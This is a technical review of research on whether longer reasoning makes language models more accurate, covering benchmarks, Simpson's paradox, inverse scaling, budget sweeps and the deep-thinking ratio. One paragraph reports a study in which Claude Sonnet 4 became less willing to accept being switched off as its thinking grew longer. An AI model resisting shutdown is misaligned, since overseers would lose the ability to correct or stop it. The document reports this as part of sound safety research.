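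Bi and colleagues found the same relationship with size on image questions, where responses got shorter as models increased from 4 billion to 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. However, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest token count in the OckBench table and the second-lowest accuracy, so a short response can also come from a model that stops before it has solved the problem.

The gaps in token use on OckBench, including the factor of 26, are larger than they would be on typical problems. To expose wasteful models, Du and colleagues kept only problems that models solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time on average, then selected those on which token use varied most. Differences between tokenizers explain little of the gap, since counts differed by at most 10 percent when the researchers ran several tokenizers on the same text.

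They combine accuracy and length in a single score,

$$S = \text{accuracy} - 10\,\ln\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000}+1\right)$$

where accuracy is in percentage points and $T$ is the average number of tokens. GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 at medium effort and 81.6 at xhigh, since the longer responses lose 4.6 more points for length and gain only 4 for accuracy. Someone who needed the most accurate answers would still choose xhigh. The score reflects Du and colleagues' judgement of how much accuracy is worth how many tokens, and a different weight in place of 10 could reverse the order.

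Berdoz and colleagues looked for something in the reasoning itself that a token count misses. They broke the reasoning of open models into individual claims, such as that a certain cell contains a 9, and linked each claim to the ones it followed from. They then divided one unit of "logical mass" equally among the starting claims and let it flow along the links. Their efficiency measure shows how concentrated that flow is:

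$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the reasoning, $|C^*|$ is the smallest number that specifies the solution, and $H$ is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when the flow is more spread out. If a model makes 64 claims about a puzzle whose solution takes 4, $\eta$ is 0 when the flow is spread evenly over all 64 claims, 0.5 when it is spread evenly over 16, and 1 when it is spread evenly over 4.

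The measure $\eta$, which describes how direct the reasoning was, had no significant correlation with token count. Reasoning with a higher $\eta$ contained fewer false claims, and its first error came later. Longer reasoning contained proportionally more checking. Qwen3 235B solved one puzzle twice, once fairly directly and once with many claims that led nowhere. Directness isn't the same as effort either, since a model can reason directly about an easy puzzle or wander while working on a hard one.

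### Why longer responses can look worse

Question difficulty affects both response length and accuracy, so pooling responses to many questions can reverse the relationship between length and accuracy found within each question. For example, a model might answer two questions many times, with half its responses to each question at one length and half at another.

| Question | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
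| Easy | 1,000 | 90% |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% |
| Hard | 8,000 | 20% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 30% |

On both questions, longer responses are more accurate, by 5 percentage points per thousand tokens. But a straight line fitted to all four rows slopes downward by 8.4 points per thousand tokens. Someone who saw only the pooled data would conclude that longer responses are less accurate, which is false for each question. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

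The covariance of tokens $T$ and accuracy $A$, which measures how they vary together, has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(T,A) = \underbrace{E[\text{Cov}(T,A \mid Q)]}_{\text{within questions}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}(E[T \mid Q],\,E[A \mid Q])}_{\text{between questions}}$$

where $Q$ is the question. With tokens in thousands and accuracy in percentage points, the part within questions is +3.1 and the part between questions is −126.6. The total is −123.4. The pooled figure therefore says almost nothing about what happens on a given question. The same caution applies to the correlations between length and accuracy in the study that introduced the deep-thinking ratio.

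Wang's reanalysis of the human comparison may have found a real instance of this reversal. On one set of relational reasoning problems, all six reasoning models wrote more when wrong than when right. But when Wang compared responses to the same problem, using only the models' data, correct responses were about 36 percent longer than wrong ones. The evidence is weak because each model made only five to eight errors, and the opposite result appeared when the models' data were combined with people's.

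On the grid puzzles, where there were many more errors, wrong responses were longer even when Wang compared responses to the same puzzle, so difficulty can't explain the difference. People, by contrast, took about 27 percent longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle. In some of the failures, people probably gave up. The quickest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. At equal length, the models' wrong responses contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than their correct ones.

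The data have only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang compares models that solved a puzzle with other models that didn't. Some of the difference in length could come from the models' abilities. Sampling one model many times on one question would remove that problem, but it would still be uncertain whether long runs cause failure or result from it. Failure can make a run long because a model usually stops soon after it finds a convincing answer but keeps looking if it can't find one.

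In Oladri and colleagues' AIME runs, for example, most of the runs that reached the token ceiling were wrong, but accuracy fell when the researchers stopped every run at 4,096 tokens. The errors in the longest runs therefore don't show that long thinking was harmful. More thinking does lower accuracy on some other tasks, an effect known as inverse scaling, but researchers established that by changing the amount of thinking themselves.

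## Experiments that vary the budget and compare the answers

A researcher can test whether more thinking would change a model's answers by giving it the same questions at several budgets or effort levels. In the running example, the researcher would ask for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 thinking tokens on the same mathematics problem, many times each, and compare how often the answer is correct. Because the problem is the same at every budget, its difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy.

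However, researchers control only the budget they request, not how many tokens the model uses. DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,000 tokens on AIME problems whatever budget it received. If accuracy stays flat as the budget rises, the extra thinking may have been useless, or the model may not have thought any longer. A study therefore has to report both the tokens requested and the tokens used. Researchers can then calculate the slope of accuracy against tokens used, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for s1. This slope measures the effect of the additional tokens only if the request affects the answer in no other way. But an effort level can also change how many files an agent reads, and a prompt that demands long thinking may change what the model thinks about. If two settings used nearly the same number of tokens, the slope between them is mostly noise.

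### Where the gains flatten

Higher effort often improves the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved all the ScrambleToolBench tasks at its highest effort level and fewer at its lowest. Because it solved them all, we can't tell from this benchmark whether still more effort would have helped.

GPT-5.5's results on OckBench's 200 problems show how poor the return can be near the top of the range.

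| Effort setting | Correct answers | Total tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 172 | 0.94 million | 5,500 |
| Xhigh | 180 | 2.65 million | 14,700 |
| Difference | 8 | 1.72 million | 214,000 |

Each additional correct answer took about 39 times as many tokens as the average correct answer at medium effort. Accuracy rose by about 0.5 percentage points per thousand tokens. That figure is uncertain because a difference of eight problems out of 200 could partly be chance, and OckBench's choice of problems probably exaggerates the number of extra tokens needed.

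Anthropic gives similar advice about Claude Fable 5.2. It recommends starting at high effort, which it says provides most of the gain in capability. It says gains above high vary by task, and that max often improves only slightly on xhigh. Anthropic gives no scores with this advice, so developers can't tell how much of the gain high effort provides or which tasks benefit from a higher setting.

The point at which gains flatten also differs between models. Anthropic recommends starting one level higher, at xhigh, for coding and agent work with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 at its lower levels often does better than earlier models did at xhigh, so changing the model can matter more than raising the effort. It advises developers who want to run the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at xhigh or max to compare it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed.

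### Tasks built to make long thinking fail

Accuracy can also fall as thinking gets longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which this happens. Models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer on four existing sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, so the researchers created their own tasks. They tested nine models from the first half of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

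Their simplest questions ask the model to count two things, so the answer is always 2. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange and ask how many fruits there are, with up to five irrelevant statements about probability in between. In another version, the distractions are pieces of Python code.

For a more realistic task, they used data on 500 students and asked for each student's grade, given facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. They also used 200 Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies.

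In their "controlled" setup, Gema and colleagues wrote a budget into the prompt, told the model in capital letters that it must use all its thinking tokens, and added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". They gave the OpenAI models low, medium or high effort instead of a number. They plotted accuracy against the tokens actually used. Token use rose with the budget for every model, though not in proportion. For Claude, they estimated the count by running the text of its thinking through an OpenAI tokenizer.

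In the natural setup, the researchers set no budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy between ranks across all the questions. The table summarises what happened as thinking got longer.

| Task | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractions | All Claude models got worse; o3-mini and o3 stayed near 100%; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved | Claude models, o4-mini and all open-weight models got worse |
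| Counting, with Python code | All Claude models got worse; OpenAI models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 got worse; most others changed little |
| Predicting grades, with no examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini clearly got worse |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved overall; most others were erratic | All nine models got worse |

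On the counting questions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking. In the controlled setup, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with mathematical distractions and to about 80 percent with code. Gema and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models noticed the distractions, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

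The instruction to use every token could itself encourage this. A model that has to write thousands of tokens about two pieces of fruit has little to write about except the distractions. Gema and colleagues tested this by running another version in which they told the model that it didn't need to use its whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractions, although Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the questions with code. The instruction therefore explains at most some of the harm.

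Familiar wording can mislead models too. In one question, there is a 50.7 percent chance that two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models tried to solve the famous birthday problem instead. In the controlled setup, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy on such questions, most of all for o3, apparently because the famous problem became harder to recognise.

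When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades, longer thinking led it to rely on less predictive facts. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, higher than any other feature. Without thinking, the model's predictions depended mainly on study time, but with longer thinking they depended more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with their grades in the prompt was a better remedy than a smaller budget, because all the models then predicted better and, except for o3-mini, no longer got worse with longer thinking.

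### When the two setups disagree

On the Zebra puzzles, when models set their own reasoning length (the natural setup), longer responses were more likely to be wrong for all nine models, but asking for more thinking raised accuracy for four of them. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking in the natural setup. It is at least as likely that models wrote longer responses there because they were having trouble with the puzzle. The longest responses did contain a lot of hypothesis testing, particularly where the model was trying to resolve contradictions.

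The paper's main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1 on these puzzles in the controlled setup, but the appendix describes the same trend as flat to noisy. The claim that long thinking harms deduction therefore rests mostly on the natural setup, where the researchers didn't vary the length of thinking. The counting results for Claude are much stronger evidence of harm, because accuracy fell in both setups.

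*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on mathematics. Among several responses to the same question, the one with the shortest thinking was more accurate than a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points over all the benchmarks. A developer who can run several attempts could keep the shortest, whatever the reason for the pattern. But this doesn't show that a single attempt would improve if the developer asked for less thinking.

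Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set tests whether the model would accept being switched off. As thinking got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at 71 to 72 percent. The researchers discussed this set because its trends were clear, while most of the other sets had flat or erratic trends. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few clear trends could appear by chance.

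All nine models are now old, and two later studies offer only indirect evidence about newer ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning helped little or not at all on questions that depend on factual knowledge, and sometimes made the answers worse. A 2026 study of hidden constraints, described below, tested newer models on questions with misleading cues, and accuracy barely changed with the budget. Neither study repeats the counting, grades or Zebra tasks, so they don't show whether a current Claude model would still make mistakes on the fruit-counting task.

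### An optimal number of steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a general explanation of why accuracy might rise with length and then fall. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also creates more chances to make a mistake. If the final answer is correct only when every step is, accuracy with $N$ steps is proportional to

$$A(N) \propto \big[(1-\sigma)(1-E)\big]^N$$

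where $\sigma$ is the chance of choosing the wrong thing to work out next and $E$ is the chance of working it out incorrectly. $E$ falls as $N$ rises, because the steps get smaller.

Suppose two models have to add up a list that needs 24 additions, and each has a 1 percent chance of setting up any given step wrongly. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes on large steps. The formula gives these accuracies for made-up error rates.

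| Steps | Additions per step | Error per step, weaker model | Accuracy, weaker model | Error per step, stronger model | Accuracy, stronger model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 1 | 0.1% | 77% | 0.1% | 77% |
| 6 | 4 | 2% | 83% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 12 | 30% | 48% | 3% | 92% |

The weaker model does best with six steps and the stronger one with two. On a list with 48 additions and the same error rates per step, the weaker model would do best with twelve steps of four additions each. So the best number of steps increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the ability of the model.

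Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems with worked solutions of different lengths. A control token set how many additions the model did in each step, so the researchers could choose the number of steps. Accuracy rose with the number of steps and then fell. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96 percent of the time with 5 steps, 89 percent with 12 and 68 percent with 24. The best number of steps was higher for harder problems and lower for models with more layers. Harder problems also did best with more additions per step, so the best number of steps rose less than in proportion to difficulty.

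They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on difficult competition mathematics, generating 60 solutions of varied length for each question. The most accurate length averaged 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the correlation between a question's difficulty and its best length was 0.57. The largest model was up to 40 percentage points more accurate at its best length than at its longest.

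That last figure probably overstates the benefit of choosing the right length. The sixty solutions were divided among many lengths, so each length had only a few, and some will have scored well by luck. The researchers then chose the length with the highest accuracy as the best. A fairer test would find the best length with one set of solutions and measure its accuracy with another.

Steps aren't tokens either, since a step can be three words or three paragraphs long. *Critical Thinking* (2025) measures length in tokens and found that performance peaked at a particular length across a range of logic and state-tracking tasks. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the length models settle on during training, like Wu and colleagues' optimum, was greater for harder problems and smaller for more powerful models. The paper attributes the shorter reasoning of more powerful models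 to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. It argues that larger models are more prone to overfitting and that long reasoning makes it worse. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that stronger models can do more in each step, so the cause of the trend remains uncertain.

The formula also ignores that reasoning models often check their work. It assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong, but s1-32B corrected its count of the letters in "raspberry" when it checked again. If later steps can correct earlier ones, adding steps may reduce the chance of a wrong answer. The theory therefore fits solutions that run straight from start to finish better than the long, self-correcting reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

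Even when each question has a best reasoning length, one setting can't provide it for all of them. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that the AIME has no single optimal length because its problems vary in difficulty. If accuracy on a whole exam peaks at 4,000 tokens, the exam may include some problems that needed 1,000 and others that needed 10,000. The study also predicts that the optimal length is shorter for more capable models.

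### A sweep in which some models received no budget

Someone who lives near a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to get washed. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) uses 100 scenarios with a hidden constraint of this kind. Each has a second version in which the constraint doesn't apply, as would be the case if the person only wanted to ask about prices.

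The second version detects models that give the cautious answer whether or not the constraint is present. Li, Krishnan and Padman subtract a model's accuracy without the constraint from its accuracy with it, and call the difference the conservative bias. A value near zero means the model does about equally well in both cases, and a large positive value means it behaves as though the constraint always applied.

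They measured it in four models with requested budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 thinking tokens and compared the results with an earlier test they describe as having no thinking.

| Model | Earlier test | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | How the model received the budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.28 | +0.85 | +0.87 | +0.83 | +0.89 | As a number, but never below 1,024 |
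| GPT-5.4 | +0.03 | +0.57 | +0.64 | +0.57 | +0.57 | As low, medium or high effort |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.13 | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.65 | +0.65 | As a number |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.09 | +0.66 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.64 | It didn't |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that turning on thinking greatly increased the bias, while the size of the budget had almost no effect. They say the bias varied by at most 0.05 between budgets, but the ranges in their table are 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.07 for GPT-5.4. These are still small compared with the change from the earlier test.

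The sweep has four budget columns, but some models had fewer than four distinct settings. Anthropic's servers don't accept a budget below 1,024 tokens, so Claude had the same budget in the first two columns. GPT-5.4 had three effort levels for four budgets, so two of its columns also used the same setting. DeepSeek-R1 had no budget control, so its four results are repetitions of one experiment. They differ by up to 0.03, which gives a rough idea of how much the numbers vary by chance.

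The study doesn't report how many thinking tokens the models used, so readers can't calculate an adherence error or tell whether the higher budgets produced more thinking. A question about a car wash may take only a few hundred tokens. If Claude stopped after 300 each time, raising the limit from 1,024 to 16,384 would have changed nothing. The flat results are evidence that requesting a larger budget doesn't remove the bias, but readers can learn little from them about the effect of longer thinking.

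The conclusion about turning on thinking has a more serious problem. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks before it answers, and the study lists the same version for all its experiments. Its bias still rose from +0.09 to about +0.66, so something other than thinking must have changed between the two tests. The same doubt applies to Gemini, because the model listed as Gemini 3 Pro was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers can't switch off its thinking.

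A difference in the prompts might explain the increase. In another part of the study, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's bias by about 0.6, which is almost exactly the size of the unexplained increase. Thinking may really have made Claude and GPT-5.4 more biased, but the same unknown difference could have affected their results too. The table also gives Claude an accuracy of −0.02 at the largest budget on scenarios without the constraint. Accuracy can't be negative, so at least that entry is wrong. To separate the effect of thinking from that of the prompt, a researcher would need to run Claude with thinking on and off, using the same prompt, and record the tokens each time.

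## Measurements of computation inside the model

Budget experiments compare a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers who have the model's weights can also record what each layer does while it generates a token. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Google use such recordings to measure what they call thinking effort. They argue that a token takes more effort if the model's prediction keeps changing until the last layers than if it settles early.

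### How the deep-thinking ratio works

Normally only the last layer's hidden state becomes a prediction, when the model multiplies it by an output matrix and converts the scores to probabilities. Chen and colleagues do the same with the state after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens:

$$p_{t,l} = \text{softmax}(W_U h_{t,l})$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ for token $t$, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

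They then compare each layer's prediction with the final layer's, using a measure of difference called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

where $H$ is entropy and $L$ is the number of layers. With entropy measured in bits, the divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where its divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is number $\lceil \rho L \rceil$ or later, where $\rho$, the depth fraction, is 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so its deep-thinking tokens are those that settle in the last six layers. The deep-thinking ratio is their share of all the tokens in the response.

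Suppose a model has ten layers and the depth fraction is 0.8, so a token counts if it settles in layer 8, 9 or 10. The table gives made-up divergences for three tokens.

| Layer | "the" | "13" | "so" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
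| 8 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"The" settles at layer 4, "13" at layer 8 and "so" at layer 5. Only "13" settles late enough to count, so the ratio is one third. A depth fraction of 0.85 would move the cutoff to layer 9 and reduce the ratio to zero.

The divergence for "so" falls below 0.5 at layer 5, rises above it again, and stays below it from layer 9 onward. Chen and colleagues use the lowest divergence up to each layer. They describe this as a strict notion of settling, but it counts a token as settled after a single early dip. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) reuses the measure but requires the divergence to stay below 0.5 in every later layer. Under that rule "so" settles at layer 9, and at a depth fraction of 0.8 the ratio doubles to two thirds.

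The 0.5 threshold can also count a token as settled at a layer that still favours a different word. If the final layer gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, an earlier layer that gives "yes" 20 percent and "no" 80 percent has a divergence of only 0.40. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) avoids this by counting a token as settled only once the layer's most probable token matches the final layer's and stays the same in all later layers.

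The measure seems to reflect content to some extent. In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled in deeper ones. The answer "13" settled in earlier layers when the model repeated it, as one would expect if repeating a result is easier than working it out.

### Correlation with accuracy

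Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA Diamond. They sampled 25 responses to each question without setting a token budget, sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the bins. They did the same with token count and several measures of confidence. The table gives the average correlation over all 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

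| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Log probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

Self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures, is higher when the model's predicted token probabilities are further from uniform. Computing it requires only the final layer.

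The ratio's average correlation with accuracy obscures some negative and weak results. On the 2024 AIME, the correlation was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. The latter model's correlations were only 0.161 on the 2025 AIME and 0.247 on HMMT. The ratio beat self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations.

Preferring shorter responses compares better with the ratio than the table suggests. Reversing the sign of the token count gives it a correlation of +0.594, though the ratio also beat this reversed count in 20 combinations. Much of the ratio's lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, whose longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, the reversed count averages 0.746 and the ratio 0.677. The ranking therefore depends on which models are included, although dropping a variant after seeing its results is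 not a sound way to choose between the two measures.

### What the five bins can hide

Averaging thousands of responses into five bins can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the bins are evenly spaced and accuracy rises in equal steps from 70 percent in the lowest to 74 percent in the highest. The correlation across the bins is exactly 1, but if every response in a bin had the same ratio, the correlation across individual responses would be only about 0.03.

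A single correlation across five points can also easily arise by chance. It has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and 12 of the ratio's 32 correlations do. The fact that 30 of the 32 are positive is stronger evidence, but they share models and questions, so they aren't independent.

How to interpret the correlation also depends on whether each bin mixes responses to different questions. Chen and colleagues say they followed the binned analysis of Gema and colleagues, who ranked the responses to each question separately. But Chen and colleagues describe their own bins only as divisions of the "sampled sequences", which could mean all the responses together. In that case, differences in difficulty between questions could produce the correlation. If they did, the ratio would be higher on easy questions than on hard ones, the opposite of what one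 would expect from a measure of effort.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluating a confidence score on pooled responses to different questions can be misleading. The paper uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In its example, a model answers two questions ten times each. All its responses to the first question score 1, and nine are correct. All its responses to the second score 0, and one is correct. The AUROC is 0.9 for the 20 responses together but 0.5 for each question separately, because the score doesn't distinguish between attempts at the same question.

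Zhou and colleagues then tested self-certainty and three similar scores on five models, using both AIME exams and GPQA Diamond. Every score was better at identifying which questions a model tended to get right than which of its attempts at one question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores performed close to chance on the second task. Yet when Chen and colleagues tested the same model on GPQA Diamond, self-certainty had correlations with accuracy of 0.89 to 0.92. The comparison is inexact because the two studies calculated self-certainty slightly differently and Zhou and colleagues averaged over three benchmarks. Still, it suggests that a score can have a binned correlation of 0.9 and be little use for choosing between two attempts. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the deep-thinking ratio, which might do better.

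Response length can also explain a score's success. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined DeepConf, which averages a model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each response by its lowest average. She had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times, and compared only responses to the same problem.

| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
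|---|---:|---:|
| Shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa accounted for length, the confidence score was no better than guessing. A longer response has more windows, so it has more chances to contain one with a low average confidence. She confirmed this within single responses to MATH-500 problems, where the lowest window average fell by 0.74 as the response grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When she shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes slow drifts, the lowest average fell by only 0.15.

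The deep-thinking ratio needs the same test, because it may also depend on length. Chen and colleagues print two responses by GPT-OSS-120B to one geometry problem. The correct response has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, and the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent. Choosing either the shorter response or the one with the higher ratio would therefore give the correct answer. The researchers compare the two measures, but they don't report how well the ratio predicts accuracy among responses of similar length.

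### Choosing among attempts with Think@n

Chen and colleagues also use the ratio to save tokens when a model attempts the same question many times. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 responses and calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each. It stops the 24 with the lowest ratios, lets the others finish, and takes their most common answer. The table compares Think@n with a vote among all 48 responses and with a version that selects by self-certainty.

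| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per problem, AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 48 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 307,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-certainty | 87.3% | 91.3% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 150,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Think@n | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 155,400 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, all 48 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 67.8% | 1,073,100 |
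| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, self-certainty | 86.7% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 548,900 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Think@n | 90.0% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 537,500 |

Think@n was at least as accurate as the full vote in all eight comparisons and used about half the tokens. Any rule that stops half the responses after 50 tokens would save about as many, even if it chose them at random. The natural control is therefore a vote among 24 randomly chosen responses, which the main comparison doesn't include. Mallappa ran a similar control for confidence scores and found that stopping unpromising responses early was no better than sampling fewer responses. Selection by self-certainty is a partial control for Think@n because it uses about as many tokens, and Think@n beat it in seven of the eight comparisons.

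The gains over the full vote are small. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B's score rises from 92.7 to 94.7 percent, or less than one additional problem solved, averaged over ten trials. Another table in the paper lists the full vote at 90.0 percent for the same model and exam, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

It is also surprising that 50 tokens are enough. In the geometry example, both responses begin by restating the problem. Over 50 tokens, ratios of 13.9 and 19.0 percent would amount to about 7 and 9.5 deep-thinking tokens. If tokens were deep independently of one another, each count would typically vary by 2 or 3 by chance. On the 2025 AIME, using 50 tokens gave higher accuracy than using 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000, which is hard to explain if the ratio tracks effort throughout a response. But those differences were only 2 to 3 percentage points and could be noise.

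The start of a response may already indicate whether the attempt will succeed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the hidden state from the first reasoning step predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, which is 98 percent of its score with the whole response. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the first step gave an AUROC of 0.686. But Zhou and colleagues found that early tokens mostly contain information about the question's difficulty, while information about whether a particular attempt is right is weaker and appears mainly near the end. Information about difficulty can't help Think@n choose among its 48 responses, because they all answer the same question.

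Their own method uses early certainty to decide how many attempts a question needs, then weights each attempt's vote by its certainty near the end. It reached 79.54 percent accuracy, compared with 78.71 percent for a vote among 256 responses, and generated 17.6 percent as many tokens.

### Late settling isn't extra computation

An ordinary model runs every token through every layer, no matter where its prediction settles. The plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* on its conference page compares the layers to the floors of a building, with easy words decided on the ground floor and difficult ones revised all the way to the top, but both kinds of word go through all the layers. Late settling would mean more computation only if the model skipped the remaining layers once a prediction had settled.

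The ratio could still indicate how many layers do useful work if the early predictions are accurate. Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's states, and an earlier layer may contain the answer in a form that the matrix can't decode. Chen and colleagues' formula also omits the normalization that models apply before the output matrix, whereas Yauw and colleagues include it.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested what the logit lens can read from models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models completed short family stories with a single token. In one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to finish "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine more relationships. Family words became readable only about two-thirds of the way through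 the layers. This point came earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen2.5, although the models have similar architectures. So two models could have different deep-thinking ratios because one's hidden states become readable later, even if both do the same amount of useful work at each layer.

In almost all the models, the last layers also lowered the probability of family words and made the prediction less certain, perhaps because they correct overconfidence. A token whose answer was ready earlier could therefore settle late because the last layers were still adjusting its probability, which doesn't look like more thinking.

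Curth and colleagues found limited evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. In some larger models, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones, but most smaller models showed little difference. When the researchers replaced hidden states from one story with those from another, they found that models generally used more layers to combine information from longer stories. They also cite two earlier studies that found no sign that models use more layers for harder tasks.

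The deep-thinking ratio is sensitive to how researchers measure the difference between layers. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures, using GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort.

| Measure of difference | Correlation, AIME 2025 | Correlation, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

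They blame the poor results for Kullback-Leibler divergence on numerical instability, which is plausible. But they also justify choosing Jensen-Shannon divergence by its higher correlation with accuracy, so that correlation isn't independent evidence that they chose the right measure of effort.

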